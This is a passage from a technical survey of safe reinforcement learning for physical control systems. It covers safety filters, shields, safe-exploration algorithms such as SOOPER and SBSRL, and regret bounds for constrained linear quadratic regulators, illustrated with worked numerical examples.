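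Yun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that had to stay in its lane and a simulated quadrotor flying a vertical loop under a ceiling. In both tasks, following the reference path perfectly would have taken the vehicle outside the permitted region. The table gives the typical root-mean-square tracking error and the share of safe runs, from 10 training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

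| Method | Lane error | Lane runs safe | Loop error | Loop runs safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase method, learned fallback | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |
| Same method, hand-designed fallback | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Conventional barrier function | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Shield that switches to a fallback | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| Expected-cost budget with adjustable λ | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |

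With a learned fallback, the quadrotor could recover from 84% of the relevant states, up from 60%. The main limitation is that the proof assumes a known plant without disturbances, which in the one-variable plant would mean knowing a exactly and setting w to zero. Filters of this kind can handle ten state variables without a grid, but engineers would have to add margins for model error before the guarantee applied to a real quadrotor.

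### Action sets in which every choice is safe

Engineers can also remove unsafe commands from the policy's options by having it choose a controller from a list instead of choosing u directly. They prove in advance that every controller on the list keeps the plant in the same region.

Suppose the policy for the one-variable plant chooses k in the command u = −k·x. Every k between 0.8 and 1 keeps the plant within |x| ≤ 1, so the policy can switch among these values at any time, even at random. For the larger region |x| ≤ 1.25, the range narrows to values between 0.7 and 0.8. For the full safe set, only k = 0.6 remains, so the policy has nothing left to learn. Giving the policy a wider range of k therefore requires keeping the plant in a smaller region.

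*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a simulated quadcopter that had to reach a point and hover. It compared a trained policy with random choices from the same list of controllers, over 40 flights each. Neither broke a limit, because the list itself ensured safety. Learning affected the quality of the flight. The trained policy changed controllers about 27 times per flight and had an average reward of −1,873, compared with 987 changes and −2,353 for random choice.

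The proof in that work gave each controller its own certificate, a function V of the tracking errors that measures how far the quadcopter is from its target. Separate certificates do not cover switching, because a state that is well inside one controller's region can be outside another's. A later version, *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026), closes this gap by requiring one function V(z) = zᵀPz for the whole list, where z is the vector of tracking errors. If Aᵢ describes the quadcopter's motion under controller i, a single pair of positive definite matrices P and Q must satisfy

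AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ⪯ −Q for every i.

V then cannot increase on the boundary of the certified region, whichever controller is active. Switching controllers does not change V either, so no sequence of switches can take the quadcopter out of the region. The proof assumes that the model is accurate and that the motors never reach their limits. It covers only bounds on the tracking errors, so any other physical limit needs a separate argument. The proof also does not cover wind, sensor noise or delay, which Tsai and colleagues tested in simulation.

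### Does filtering cost performance?

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not limit what a policy can achieve, as many researchers have assumed it must. They define a perfect filter as one that passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe if the next state is certain to lie in the largest possible safe set.

A perfect filter leaves any safe policy unchanged, so that policy earns the same reward with or without the filter. It corrects any other policy into a safe one. The best filtered policy therefore earns exactly as much as the best safe policy. Designers can treat the filter as part of the plant and train with an ordinary algorithm, which keeps any convergence guarantee it had.

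The theorem requires every run to start in the safe set, rewards to be bounded, and the plant, reward and filter to stay the same over time. The chillers described earlier would violate the last condition as their heat exchangers fouled. The filter used in training must also stay in place afterwards. The theorem applies to the end of learning, so it does not bound the reward lost during training.

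The hardest condition to meet is a perfect filter. Suppose the true value of a is 1.1 and the one-variable plant runs most cheaply at 2.5 degrees above target. A filter built for a between 0.9 and 1.3 holds the deviation below 1.67, and training cannot recover the lost savings. The filter is perfect for the engineers' confidence set but too strict for the actual plant. Learned filters can also be too permissive. *FAITH* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for a perfect filter but notes that its own learned filter only approximates one, so the proof does not cover the deployed controller.

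Oh and colleagues tested filters on a simulated wheeled robot with more than 40 observed variables, using two tasks and five training runs per method. One filter simulated a learned fallback until the robot came to rest, a known safe state. It allowed no violations, and policies trained with it matched or exceeded the return of policies trained without a filter. In the task that rewarded fast driving close to a wall, they also learned faster because they spent no time on crashes. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods.

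Jun and Joa bound the loss for imperfect filters. If the filtered and original policies never differ by more than a Kullback-Leibler divergence δ in any state, and no single action is more than ε better or worse than the policy's average, the lost return is at most

√2·γ·ε·√δ / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 1,400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative. It would guarantee a loss below 10 only if δ were below about 0.0000005, which would require a filter that hardly ever changes an action.

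Training with the filter matters more in practice. When Yun and colleagues added their filter to the quadrotor's policy only after training, every run was safe, but tracking was 41 to 45% worse than with a policy trained with the filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) shows that the learning update for a randomized policy should use the command the policy proposed, even if the plant received a different one. For example, if the policy proposed 0 and the plant received −0.78, the algorithm can adjust the policy's probability of proposing 0.

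### Choosing a filter

| Filter | Knowledge needed | Computing at each step | Usual cause of excessive caution | When no action passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | A valid barrier and the effect of each command | One small optimization | A barrier that covers too little of the safe set | Relax the condition or call a fallback |
| Predictive filter | A model accurate over the whole plan, and a terminal set | An optimization over N steps | Short plans and wide tubes | Follow the last valid plan |
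| Shield | A model for predicting the fallback, and a region the fallback can hold | N predicted steps | A weak fallback controller | Run the fallback |
| Certified action set | A model good enough to certify every controller on the list | None beyond the policy | One certificate for the whole list | No response outside the certified region |

A plant that changes slowly leaves time for heavier calculations. The chillers' five-minute interval is ample for computing a long plan, whereas a quadrotor needs an answer within milliseconds. On a graphics processor, Yun and colleagues' filter took 0.62 milliseconds per decision with only a ceiling to avoid, and 0.82 with two walls as well. Much of that computation goes into predicting the fallback, so the filter needs the same kind of knowledge as a shield, though it makes small corrections like a barrier function.

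If the engineers already trust a fallback controller, a shield is usually the easiest filter to justify because they need to prove the least, but it intervenes abruptly. A predictive filter is better when the plant must work close to its limits and the model is good.

### How filters fail

An optimization can fail to find a solution because the plant has left the safe set, the plan is too short, or the solver ran out of time. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) handles this by keeping the last valid plan, dropping its first command and adding the fallback controller at the end. The old plan remains safe as long as its predictions covered the plant's true behaviour. This condition does not hold if the optimization failed because a disturbance exceeded the assumed bound.

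CAPSULE relaxes the barrier condition but heavily penalizes the amount of relaxation. At x = 2, the one-variable plant could reach 2.1 even with full cooling, so the condition must be relaxed by at least 0.43. The filter's response depends on the penalty's weight. If the filter minimizes the sum of the squared change to a proposed command of 0 and the squared relaxation, weighted equally, it sends only −0.72, although −1 is available. A relaxed filter always returns a command, so the operators need an alarm on the size of the relaxation to know when the guarantee no longer holds.

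Some failures come from the filtering method rather than the plant. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned filter had no violations under strong noise, where a conventional predictive filter found no feasible plan. However, the evidence that the learned filter is safe comes from tests, while the predictive filter at least reports its failure.

**Chattering.** A policy that doesn't account for its filter may keep proposing the same unsafe command. Suppose the true value of a is 1, the disturbance is steady at 0.5 and the policy always proposes 0. At x = 0.8, a shield built for a up to 1.3 allows the command, and the deviation rises to 1.3. The shield then applies full cooling, and the deviation returns to 0.8. This cycle keeps the temperature safe, but running at full power every other step is bad for the cooler. A filter that makes the smallest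 correction instead settles at a deviation of about 1.28 with a steady command of −0.5. Frequent switches between the policy and the fallback are a sign of chattering.

**Delay and sensor error.** At x = 1, the filter allows −0.13, after which the deviation can reach 1.67. If the next reading arrives late and the filter still uses the reading of 1, it allows −0.13 again, and the deviation can reach 2.53. If the sensor reads 1.5 when the true value is 1.6, the filter allows −0.78, and the deviation can reach 1.80. Both results are outside the safe set. The remedy is to check every state consistent with the reading. For a sensor error of up to 0.1, this lowers the largest allowed command at a reading of 1.5 from −0.78 to −0.91.

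The controlled system also moves between sensor readings. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) therefore enforces a slightly smaller set of allowed states at each sampling time, so that the spacecraft cannot point into the forbidden zone before the next sample. Engineers can detect a wrong delay or sensor bound by comparing each new measurement with the range the filter predicted for it. A filter cannot detect an error shared by every sensor it uses, which is one reason industrial plants keep a separate protection system.

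**Dependence on the filter.** A policy trained behind a filter need not learn to avoid unsafe actions itself, because the filter blocks them. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from their trained quadrotor, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to zero. Goodall's policies were also unsafe without the shield. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) makes use of this dependence by training policies to cooperate with their filter and avoid needless corrections, so it requires the same filter in training and in use. An engineer who later replaces the filter, even with a better one, has to test the policy again.

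A controller that keeps learning after installation can also work against its filter. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) shows this in a simulated aircraft whose controller adjusted its parameters to make the aircraft follow a reference model. When the filter held back a command, the aircraft fell short of the reference, and the controller increased its parameters to correct the shortfall until they reached their permitted bound. Including the filter's changes in the reference model prevented this. Without that correction, the flight could look safe while the controller became steadily more aggressive, so operators should monitor the proposed commands as well as the ones the plant receives.

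## Exploring while the plant model is uncertain

A safety filter blocks dangerous commands, but it does not make the learner collect the data that would let it be less cautious. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) notes that a policy behind a filter can explore arbitrarily badly. Safe-exploration methods therefore plan the data collection as well. Each trial has to be safe given what the learner knows so far, and its results should expand the set of policies available for the next trial.

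### The common procedure

Most of these methods repeat the same loop:

1. Start with at least one policy that is safe for every model in the initial confidence set.
2. Work out the expected cost of other policies under the worst model in the set, and allow only those that stay within the budget.
3. Run an allowed policy that is likely to produce informative data.
4. Remove the models that the data contradict. This lowers the worst-case costs, so more policies pass the check.

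In the one-variable plant with disturbances of at most 1 degree and a limit of 5 degrees, the policy u = −k·x keeps the deviation within the limit if k is within 0.8 of a. If the engineers know only that a lies between 0.3 and 1.7, the values of k that are safe for every possible plant run from 0.9 to 1.1. The true a is 1.4, so k = 1.4 would give the smallest deviations. But it would break the limit if a were below 0.6, so the learner may use it only after the data have ruled out those values of a.

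A learner designed only to keep deviations small would take the midpoint, a = 1, as its estimate and choose k = 1. On the true plant, the deviation could then reach 1.67 degrees. With k = 0.9, at the edge of the permitted range, it could reach 2 degrees, but larger deviations more quickly narrow the interval for a. The learner may never reach the best policy unless it accepts slightly worse control at first.

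The procedure comes from safe Bayesian optimization, which tunes a few machine settings by trial. SafeOpt (2015) uses a Gaussian process to estimate how safe each setting is and tries only those that are safe with high probability. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) point out in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that SafeOpt can jump to any setting it has certified, whereas a machine reaches a new state only by passing through others. Work from 2016 onwards, on plants with finitely many states, also required a safe path to each new state and back. Other researchers applied safe Bayesian optimization to policy parameters. This worked well on real machines, but only for simple policies such as PID controllers, which have three gains. ActSafe instead learns a model of the plant and uses it to evaluate whole policies, so it can train neural networks, including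 ones that control a simulated robot from camera images.

ActSafe starts with policies already known to be safe. It admits a new policy if the worst-case cost of one of these, plus a bound on how much the two policies' costs can differ, is within the budget. With a budget of 10 and a worst-case cost of 7, it can admit any policy for which that bound is at most 3. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the reward and runs whichever safe policy visits the states where the model is least certain. After that it maximizes the reward. As and colleagues prove that the method is safe throughout and finds a near-optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. However, the plant may perform very poorly while the method is ignoring the reward.

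### SOOPER: switching to the fallback in time

Wendl and colleagues do without a separate exploration stage. Their algorithm, SOOPER, needs a fallback controller from the start, for example a cautious policy from a simulator or from logs. The learned policy stays in control only while the fallback could still take over and keep the episode's expected cost within the budget d. Before each action, SOOPER does the following:

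1. It adds up the discounted cost of the episode so far.
2. It makes a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback to the end.
3. If the total is below d, it sends the proposed action. Otherwise the fallback takes over for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 10 and discounting is negligible. After 40 steps the plant has incurred a cost of 4, and the estimated cost of taking the proposed action and then switching to the fallback is 5. The total is 9, so SOOPER sends the action. The action adds 1, bringing the incurred cost to 5, and the estimate for the next proposed action is 6. The total would be 11, so the fallback takes over. The expected cost is still within budget because the previous total of 9 already allowed for a takeover at this point. However, a bad disturbance may have left the plant in a worse state than expected,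 so this run can still end above 10.

The estimate in step 2 comes from simulating the fallback on the mean model, with a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

E[Σ γᵗ·(c(t) + λ·σ(t))],

where σ(t) is the model's standard deviation at the state and action reached at time t. The safety theorem needs

λ = C·(γ/(1 − γ))·(1 + √n)·β/σ_w,

where C is the largest cost per step (or the largest value of the kernel, if that is greater), n the number of state variables, β the width of the confidence band and σ_w the standard deviation of the noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 1, β = 2 and σ_w = 1, λ is 396. A model standard deviation of 0.0025 at every step, a quarter of one percent of the noise, would then add 99 to the estimate, although the largest possible total cost is 100. The fallback would run nearly all the time until the model had become extremely accurate. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues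 treated λ as a setting to be chosen.

The learned policy trains on runs simulated with the current model. Each run ends when the fallback would take over, and the policy receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would earn from there. If the fallback would earn between 30 and 50, the final reward is 30. A policy that could have continued safely and earned 60 would have scored higher, so training favours policies that do not trigger the switch. Ending the run also replaces the cost constraint, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy. To encourage exploration, SOOPER adds to the reward a bonus proportional to the model's standard deviation. The bonus leads the policy towards unfamiliar states even where the predicted reward is low, because data from those states may make a better policy admissible.

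By the safety theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost is at most d in every episode. The proof has two cases. If the fallback takes over, the last check that passed already accounted for the cost of the takeover. If the fallback never takes over, the running count stayed below d in expectation.

The regret theorem bounds the cumulative regret over N episodes by a constant times

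Γ^(7/2)·√N.

Γ is the maximum information gain, the most that roughly N·log N measurements could reveal about the plant. The proof splits each episode's regret into reward lost through unnecessary takeovers and through planning with an inaccurate model. Each loss is at most a multiple of the model uncertainty along the path the plant took, and running the plant along that path reduces the uncertainty. For very smooth plants, Γ grows only as a power of log N, so the average regret per episode goes to zero. For rougher plants, Γ can grow as a power of N. If the exponent is 1/7 or more, the regret bound grows at least as fast as N and no longer shows that the average regret shrinks.

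The theorem also assumes that, from every state, the fallback incurs no more cost than the best policy. If it incurs more, SOOPER converges to the best policy among those that always let the fallback take over without exceeding the budget, which may not be the best policy overall.

### One policy for every sampled plant

Vignola and colleagues object that penalties of this kind make the learner too cautious and that exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Their algorithm, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), draws M complete plant models from a Gaussian process before learning starts. In each episode it looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the mean model, subject to two conditions:

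- The expected cost is at most d − Δ under every one of the M models.
- The model's standard deviation, added up over the episode, is expected to reach at least a set threshold.

With a budget of 10 and a margin Δ of 1, a policy whose expected costs under three sampled models are 6, 8 and 9.5 fails the first condition, although its average cost is 7.8. As data come in, SBSRL clips each model to the current confidence band. If a sampled model predicts 3.0 degrees where the band now runs from 1.8 to 2.4, the prediction becomes 2.4. The safety proof holds without this later clipping, but the learner would then remain as cautious as it was at the start.

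The second condition makes exploration a constraint. The learner gives up some reward to gather information only when the policy with the highest reward does not visit enough unfamiliar states. Once no safe policy can reach the threshold, the model is accurate along every path that a safe policy might take, so learning stops and SBSRL returns the safe policy with the highest reward.

The threshold in the theorem is ε·σ_w/(2·G·T·β), where ε is the permitted loss in the final return, G the largest reward or cost per step and T the length of an episode. With ε = 1, σ_w = 1, G = 1, T = 100 and β = 2, the threshold is 0.0025 for the whole episode. Vignola and colleagues found the theoretical value hard to estimate and tuned the threshold instead. When they set it too high, no policy could meet it, so the condition switched off early and the learner soon behaved like one with no exploration requirement.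 A threshold that was too low slowed learning.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that SBSRL runs has an expected cost within the budget, and learning stops after a number of episodes that grows as 1/ε², apart from a factor for the information gain. The final policy is then within ε of the best policy in a slightly tightened safe set, but only if a continuous series of safe policies connects that best policy to the starting ones. Suppose a car's starting route passes an obstacle on the left, and a faster route passes it on the right. If every route in between hits the obstacle, the theorem does not guarantee that the car will find the faster one. The theorem also does not limit the reward lost during learning, whereas SOOPER's regret bound does.

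### How many samples the proof needs

The safety proof works if at least one sampled model lies within a distance ζ of the true plant at every state and action. The margin Δ covers the remaining difference. The chance that a single draw is that close is at least

p = exp(−n·(B²/2 + φ(ζ))),

where n is the number of state variables and B bounds how irregular the gap between the plant and the prior guess can be. The small-ball exponent φ(ζ) describes how rarely a random function from the Gaussian process stays within ζ of its mean everywhere. An exponent of 3 means that about 5% of them do. All M draws miss with probability at most (1 − p)^M, so keeping that probability below δ takes

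M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 3, two state variables give p = exp(−10), or about 0.000045, and M is about 66,000. With four state variables, p = exp(−20) and M is about 1.5 billion.

An exponent of 3 is optimistic, because it requires a fairly large ζ, and the margin grows with ζ:

Δ = ζ·√n·T²·C/σ_w.

With two state variables, 100 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step and σ_w = 1, a margin of 1 requires ζ to be about 0.00007. If the prior standard deviation is 1, a random function has about a 0.006% chance of being that close to its mean even at a single point, so φ is at least 9.8, which makes M at least 50 billion.

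In practice, Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and 5 with neural networks. For two state variables and an exponent of 3, the formula guarantees only a 0.14% probability that 30 samples include a close one. The researchers describe the formula as a worst-case bound and report that far fewer samples were enough to produce safe policies. That may well be true of the plants they tried, but the evidence that the 30-sample version is safe comes from experiments.

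### Trials in simulation and on a race car

Both groups tested their algorithms in simulation and on the same kind of fast remote-controlled car, which receives 60 commands a second and has to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres. Delays in the motors and motion-capture system make the car hard to model. The penalty for a collision is the kinetic energy lost, so it is much smaller for a light touch than for a crash.

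| Trial | Training runs | What the cost measured | Cost during learning | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER, five simulated tasks | 5 per task | Collisions, or joints and carts beyond their limits | Within budget throughout | At least about equal to that of any other method that stayed within budget |
| SOOPER, real car | 5 | Collision energy, and leaving the arena | Within budget throughout | About twice the fallback's |
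| SBSRL with Gaussian processes, simulated pendulum and cart-pole | 5 per task | Angular speed; the cart's distance from the centre | Within budget in every episode | Near-optimal |
| SBSRL with neural networks, five simulated tasks | 25 per task | Budgets set for each task | Within budget in every episode | Higher than that of the other safe methods, including SOOPER |
| SBSRL with neural networks, real car | 3, of 75 episodes each | Collision energy, with a budget of 15 | Within budget throughout | Higher than the starting policy's |

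SOOPER's fallback for the car came from a simulator based on the physics of driving. In a second set of five runs, Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback on 25,000 recorded steps (about ten minutes) of real driving, and the costs again stayed within budget. SBSRL also began with 25,000 real steps, collected by a safe but slow policy.

An expected cost is an average over infinitely many runs, so every trial could only estimate it. Wendl and colleagues averaged 128 simulated runs for each estimate. For the car, both groups report the mean cost over their training runs, of which one group had five and the other three. This mean can be within budget even if one run exceeds it.

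Removing the pessimism led to violations. When Vignola and colleagues enforced the constraint only on the mean model, the learner exceeded the budget on both the pendulum and the cart-pole. On the real car, the equivalent change led to higher costs during training. For SOOPER on the cart-pole, a larger λ made the learner keep to the budget more consistently but earn slightly less reward. With SBSRL's neural networks, five models were enough to stay safe on the cart-pole, and adding more widened the safety margin but slightly lowered the return.

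Other tests changed one part of SOOPER at a time. When simulated runs no longer ended at the switch to the fallback, the policy kept incurring high costs on the cart-pole and the simulated car, because nothing in its training discouraged it from triggering the fallback. In a navigation task with a smaller target than before, a policy that started from the fallback's behaviour learned to reach the target, while one that started from scratch had not succeeded after 200 episodes. A hand-designed fallback that only braked was also safe, but the robot learned more slowly with it.

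These results are only loosely linked to the theorems. The neural-network versions of both algorithms fall outside the Gaussian-process analysis, and Vignola and colleagues call theirs an empirical heuristic. Even their main Gaussian-process experiments drew a new random prediction at each time step, whereas the proof requires each sample to be a single plant that stays the same across time steps. Vignola and colleagues tested the version from the proof separately, still with 30 samples, and it had no violations either. A third version, which drew new plants from the updated Gaussian process in every episode, went slightly over the cart-pole's budget of 1.5. Averaged over five training runs, its worst excess was about 0.025.

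### What the assumptions require

SafeOpt, ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL all need a known smoothness bound B. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) observes that SafeOpt has no formal guarantee with a fixed B in practice, because nobody knows whether the chosen value is large enough. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that, for realistic problems, it currently seems impossible to derive B from what engineers know. If B is too small, the confidence band can miss the true plant and the learner can break its limits. If B is much too large, no new policy passes the check and learning gets stuck. In the example with two state variables, raising B from 2 to 3 also increases the number of samples SBSRL needs from 66,000 to about 9.8 million.

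*PACSBO* (2024) estimates the bound B from the data, while *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates it and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. Others would drop B altogether. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while it depends on such a bound. A Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the plant's response can change, is easier to justify from physics, but it can also be wrong.

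If B is too small, measurements will fall outside the predicted band, even after allowing for noise, but this may happen too late. For example, if a valve sticks only beyond 80% opening, the model can fit every measurement below 80%, and the first measurement outside the band comes from the same step that opens the valve past 80% and causes the trouble.

The model must be calibrated, meaning that the true plant lies inside the band at every state and action, in every episode. Neural networks don't guarantee this, and several networks can make the same wrong prediction, as an earlier section described. Operators can check calibration by counting how often the next state falls outside its predicted range. With SOOPER, they can also compare the fallback's actual cost after each takeover with the pessimistic estimate made for it. A single takeover can exceed its estimate through bad luck, but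 if the average cost over many takeovers exceeds the average estimate, the model is too confident.

Both proofs also assume that the plant stays the same, since they keep only models that agree with the data from every episode. A heat exchanger that fouls over months may eventually match none of these models. The clearest sign of this is that the confidence bands from different months no longer overlap.

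**A safe starting policy.** Engineers can test whether the starting policy is safe before learning begins by running it alone and comparing its average cost with the budget. This test is incomplete for SOOPER, because the fallback run alone visits only the states its own actions lead to, but during learning it takes over in states the learned policy has reached. The test should therefore include takeovers from unusual states, in a simulator or under supervision. SBSRL has no fallback to test, but if its sampled models leave no safe policy at the start, the engineers' prior knowledge is too weak for learning on the plant.

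The guarantee requires **resets**, meaning that each episode starts from the same distribution of initial states. A reactor in continuous operation starts each episode in the state where the last one ended, which may be hotter than any state the guarantee covers. Operators can easily detect this violation if they record the starting states and watch for drift, but it is hard to fix. Both groups list learning without resets as an open problem.

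SOOPER's proof covers only noise added to the state. This is the one assumption that Wendl and colleagues broke on purpose. They trained fallbacks without actuator noise, then added uniform random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that range from −1 to 1. SOOPER stayed within budget on all the tasks, which is useful evidence that it is robust to errors of that size.

Whether an assessor could accept these assumptions for a particular plant is a matter for the section on certification.

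### Expected cost and single steps

SOOPER and SBSRL guarantee that expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning, which most budget methods do not, and they do not need an accurate model at the start. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual choice as one between budget methods, which are safe only after learning has converged, and methods that constrain every step but need an accurate model. Because the budget applies only to expected cost, many low-cost runs can still offset one with a very high cost, which is the weakness described earlier. Vignola and colleagues state that their theorem does not limit the cost of each run. Narava and colleagues give this weakness as a reason for checking individual actions with a filter.

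As an earlier section showed, a small enough budget also limits how many runs contain any crossing. Without discounting, d = 0.01 limits it to one run in 100. The theorems' conditions are hard to meet with such a small budget. With the values used earlier, SOOPER's penalty alone would exceed 0.01 unless the model's standard deviation averaged less than 0.00000025, and SBSRL's margin would require a sampled plant within 0.0000007 of the true one.

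Murali and colleagues prove safety at every step. Their example is a Mars rover that does not know how safe each patch of ground is. It estimates the safety of a patch by averaging noisy measurements from within a chosen radius. The error is at most the Lipschitz constant times that radius, plus a noise term that shrinks as measurements accumulate. The rover may enter a new patch only if the patch's worst-case safety value meets a threshold and the rover can get there and back over ground already known to be safe. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, a known patch has a value of at least 0.8, and the value is assumed to change by at most 0.1 per metre. Every patch within 3 metres then passes the safety check. If the value can actually change by 0.3 per metre, a patch 3 metres away could have a value as low as −0.1.

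With probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe patch. On artificial grids and Martian terrain data, the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as a Gaussian-process method and had no violations. It needs no resets, because the rover can always drive back. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and exact knowledge of where each action leads. A rover moving between squares on a map comes close to meeting that condition, but a heated vessel does not, because its controller has to learn how each command affects the next temperature.

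## How fast regret can grow when limits must hold at every step

SOOPER and SBSRL require the system to be reset between episodes. A reactor in continuous operation cannot be reset this way, and it must stay within its limits at every step of one long run. Most regret bounds for this harder setting are for linear systems.

### The linear quadratic regulator

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the problem of controlling the plant

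x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)

so that the total of xᵀQx + uᵀRu is as small as possible. The state x and the command u can now be vectors. The matrices A and B describe the plant, while Q and R set the price of deviations and commands. In the learning version, A and B are unknown. For the one-variable plant with a = 1.4, a cost of x² + u² and disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the best controller is u = −0.986·x, which costs 2.38 per step on average.

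LQR is the standard test case because the problem without limits is well understood. A formula gives the best controller for a known plant, several algorithms learn an unknown plant with regret of order √T over T steps, and no algorithm can do better in general. If the proven regret bound grows faster than √T once limits are added, either the limits make the problem harder or the algorithm or its proof is weak. With limits, the best controller has no simple formula even for a known plant, so researchers compare the learner with the best controller from a simpler class.

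### Why limits make model errors expensive

If we ignore constants and logarithms, regret after a million steps is 1,000 units of cost when it grows as √T and 10,000 when it grows as T^(2/3). The best controller above would accumulate a total cost of 2.38 million, so these are 0.04% and 0.42% of that total. A million steps take 28 hours at ten steps a second, or nine and a half years at the chillers' five-minute interval.

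Without limits, small errors in the controller raise the cost very little, because the cost curve is flat at its minimum. In the one-variable plant, an error of 0.01 in k adds 0.0004 to the cost per step and an error of 0.1 adds 0.0375, so the added cost grows with the square of the error.

Now suppose the probability that the temperature exceeds about 3.15 degrees must be at most 0.001 at each step. This requires k to be within 0.2 of a, so the best allowed value is 1.2. A learner that knows a only to within 0.01 must use k = 1.21 in case a is 1.41, which adds a loss of 0.0147 per step. An uncertainty of 0.1 adds 0.176. The loss is now roughly proportional to the error, and the 0.01 error causes 36 times as much loss as it did without the limit.

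These losses determine how long the learner should experiment. Suppose it probes the plant for N steps, each of which adds one unit of loss, and is left with a model error of about 1/√N. Without limits, the total loss is about N + T/N, which is smallest at N = √T. With limits, it is about N + T/√N, which is smallest when N is close to T^(2/3). Schiffer and Janson get their T^(2/3) bound from this trade-off. To reach √T under limits, the learner must keep learning after the probing ends. If its error falls as 1/√t throughout the run, losses proportional to the error add up to only about 2√T.

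### Limits that hold for every disturbance

*Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* proved a T^(2/3) regret bound in 2021 for limits that must hold under every disturbance in a bounded set. Its algorithm computes each command as a weighted combination of recent disturbances, which it estimates by comparing the measured states with the model's predictions. A quadratic program optimizes the weights, using tightened limits to allow for model error, probing, disturbances too old to be included, and changes of policy.

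Changes of policy need an allowance because a switch between two safe policies can itself be unsafe. Consider the plant x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + u(t) + w(t) with disturbances of at most 1:

- The old policy, u(t) = −0.25·w(t−2), gives x(t+1) = w(t) + 0.5·w(t−1).
- The new policy, u(t) = −w(t−1) + 0.25·w(t−2), gives x(t+1) = w(t) − 0.5·w(t−1).

Each policy on its own keeps the deviation within 1.5. Just after the switch, however, the old policy still affects the state, and x(t+1) = w(t) − 0.5·w(t−1) + 0.5·w(t−2), which can reach 2. The 2021 algorithm therefore changes the weights in small steps, passing through an intermediate policy that is safe under both the old and the new confidence set.

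The algorithm divides the run into periods, each ending at twice the time the previous one did. In a period of a million steps, it probes for about 10,000 steps, updates the model and then runs without probing. Probing throughout the period would be worse, because weak probing leaves a large model error and strong probing adds a lot of regret. Even at the best strength, regret would be of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000.

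The commands always stay within their limits, but the states do so with a probability that the designer sets, since a confidence set can miss the true plant. Engineers must supply an initial set of models that contains the plant, one linear controller that stabilizes every model in the set, and evidence that some linear controller meets the limits with a margin. In the regret theorem, the allowance for initial model error can be at most a quarter of the margin on the states.

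### Free information at the limit

A learner cannot separate a from the heater's strength b using only data from a linear controller. With u = −0.9·x, for instance, a plant with a = 1.4 and b = 1 behaves exactly like one with a = 0.95 and b = 0.5. Learners that don't have to obey limits add random commands to tell such plants apart.

A limit can also make the two plants distinguishable. Suppose the expected next deviation must not exceed 4. As an earlier section showed, a controller that respects this limit sends −10 at a deviation of 10, instead of the usual −9. The first plant then moves to 4 on average and the second to 4.5, so the controller can tell them apart from the data. Schiffer and Janson call this effect "free exploration", since the limit required the larger correction anyway.

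The effect depends on disturbances being large enough to push the plant to its limit often. In this example, the controller departs from the linear rule only when the deviation exceeds 8. This almost never happens when the disturbances have a standard deviation of 1, but it happens on about 15% of steps when the standard deviation is 5. With these larger disturbances, the model error falls as 1/√t without deliberate probing, which gives regret of order √T.

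Schiffer and Janson gave a different argument for small disturbances in 2025. If the plant rarely reaches the limit, the learner can use the best controller for the unconstrained problem and correct it when necessary. Corrections occur on a fraction of about T^(−1/4) of the steps and add about T^(−1/4) of regret each. Over a million steps, that is 32,000 corrections at 0.032 each, or a regret of about 1,000. Their algorithm probes for √T steps to decide whether the disturbances are large or small relative to the limits, then chooses its method to match. If they are large, it uses the plausible model whose best controller corrects deviations least, so that the plant keeps reaching the limit and the learner keeps getting information.

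This establishes √T regret for a plant with one state and one command, with limits on the state only. In plants with more variables, one command may be unable to bring the state back within its limits in a single step. A heater in a vessel's jacket, for instance, warms the jacket first and the contents later. If disturbances are also unbounded, it is unclear what a limit on the expected next state should require.

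### Scaled-back optimism

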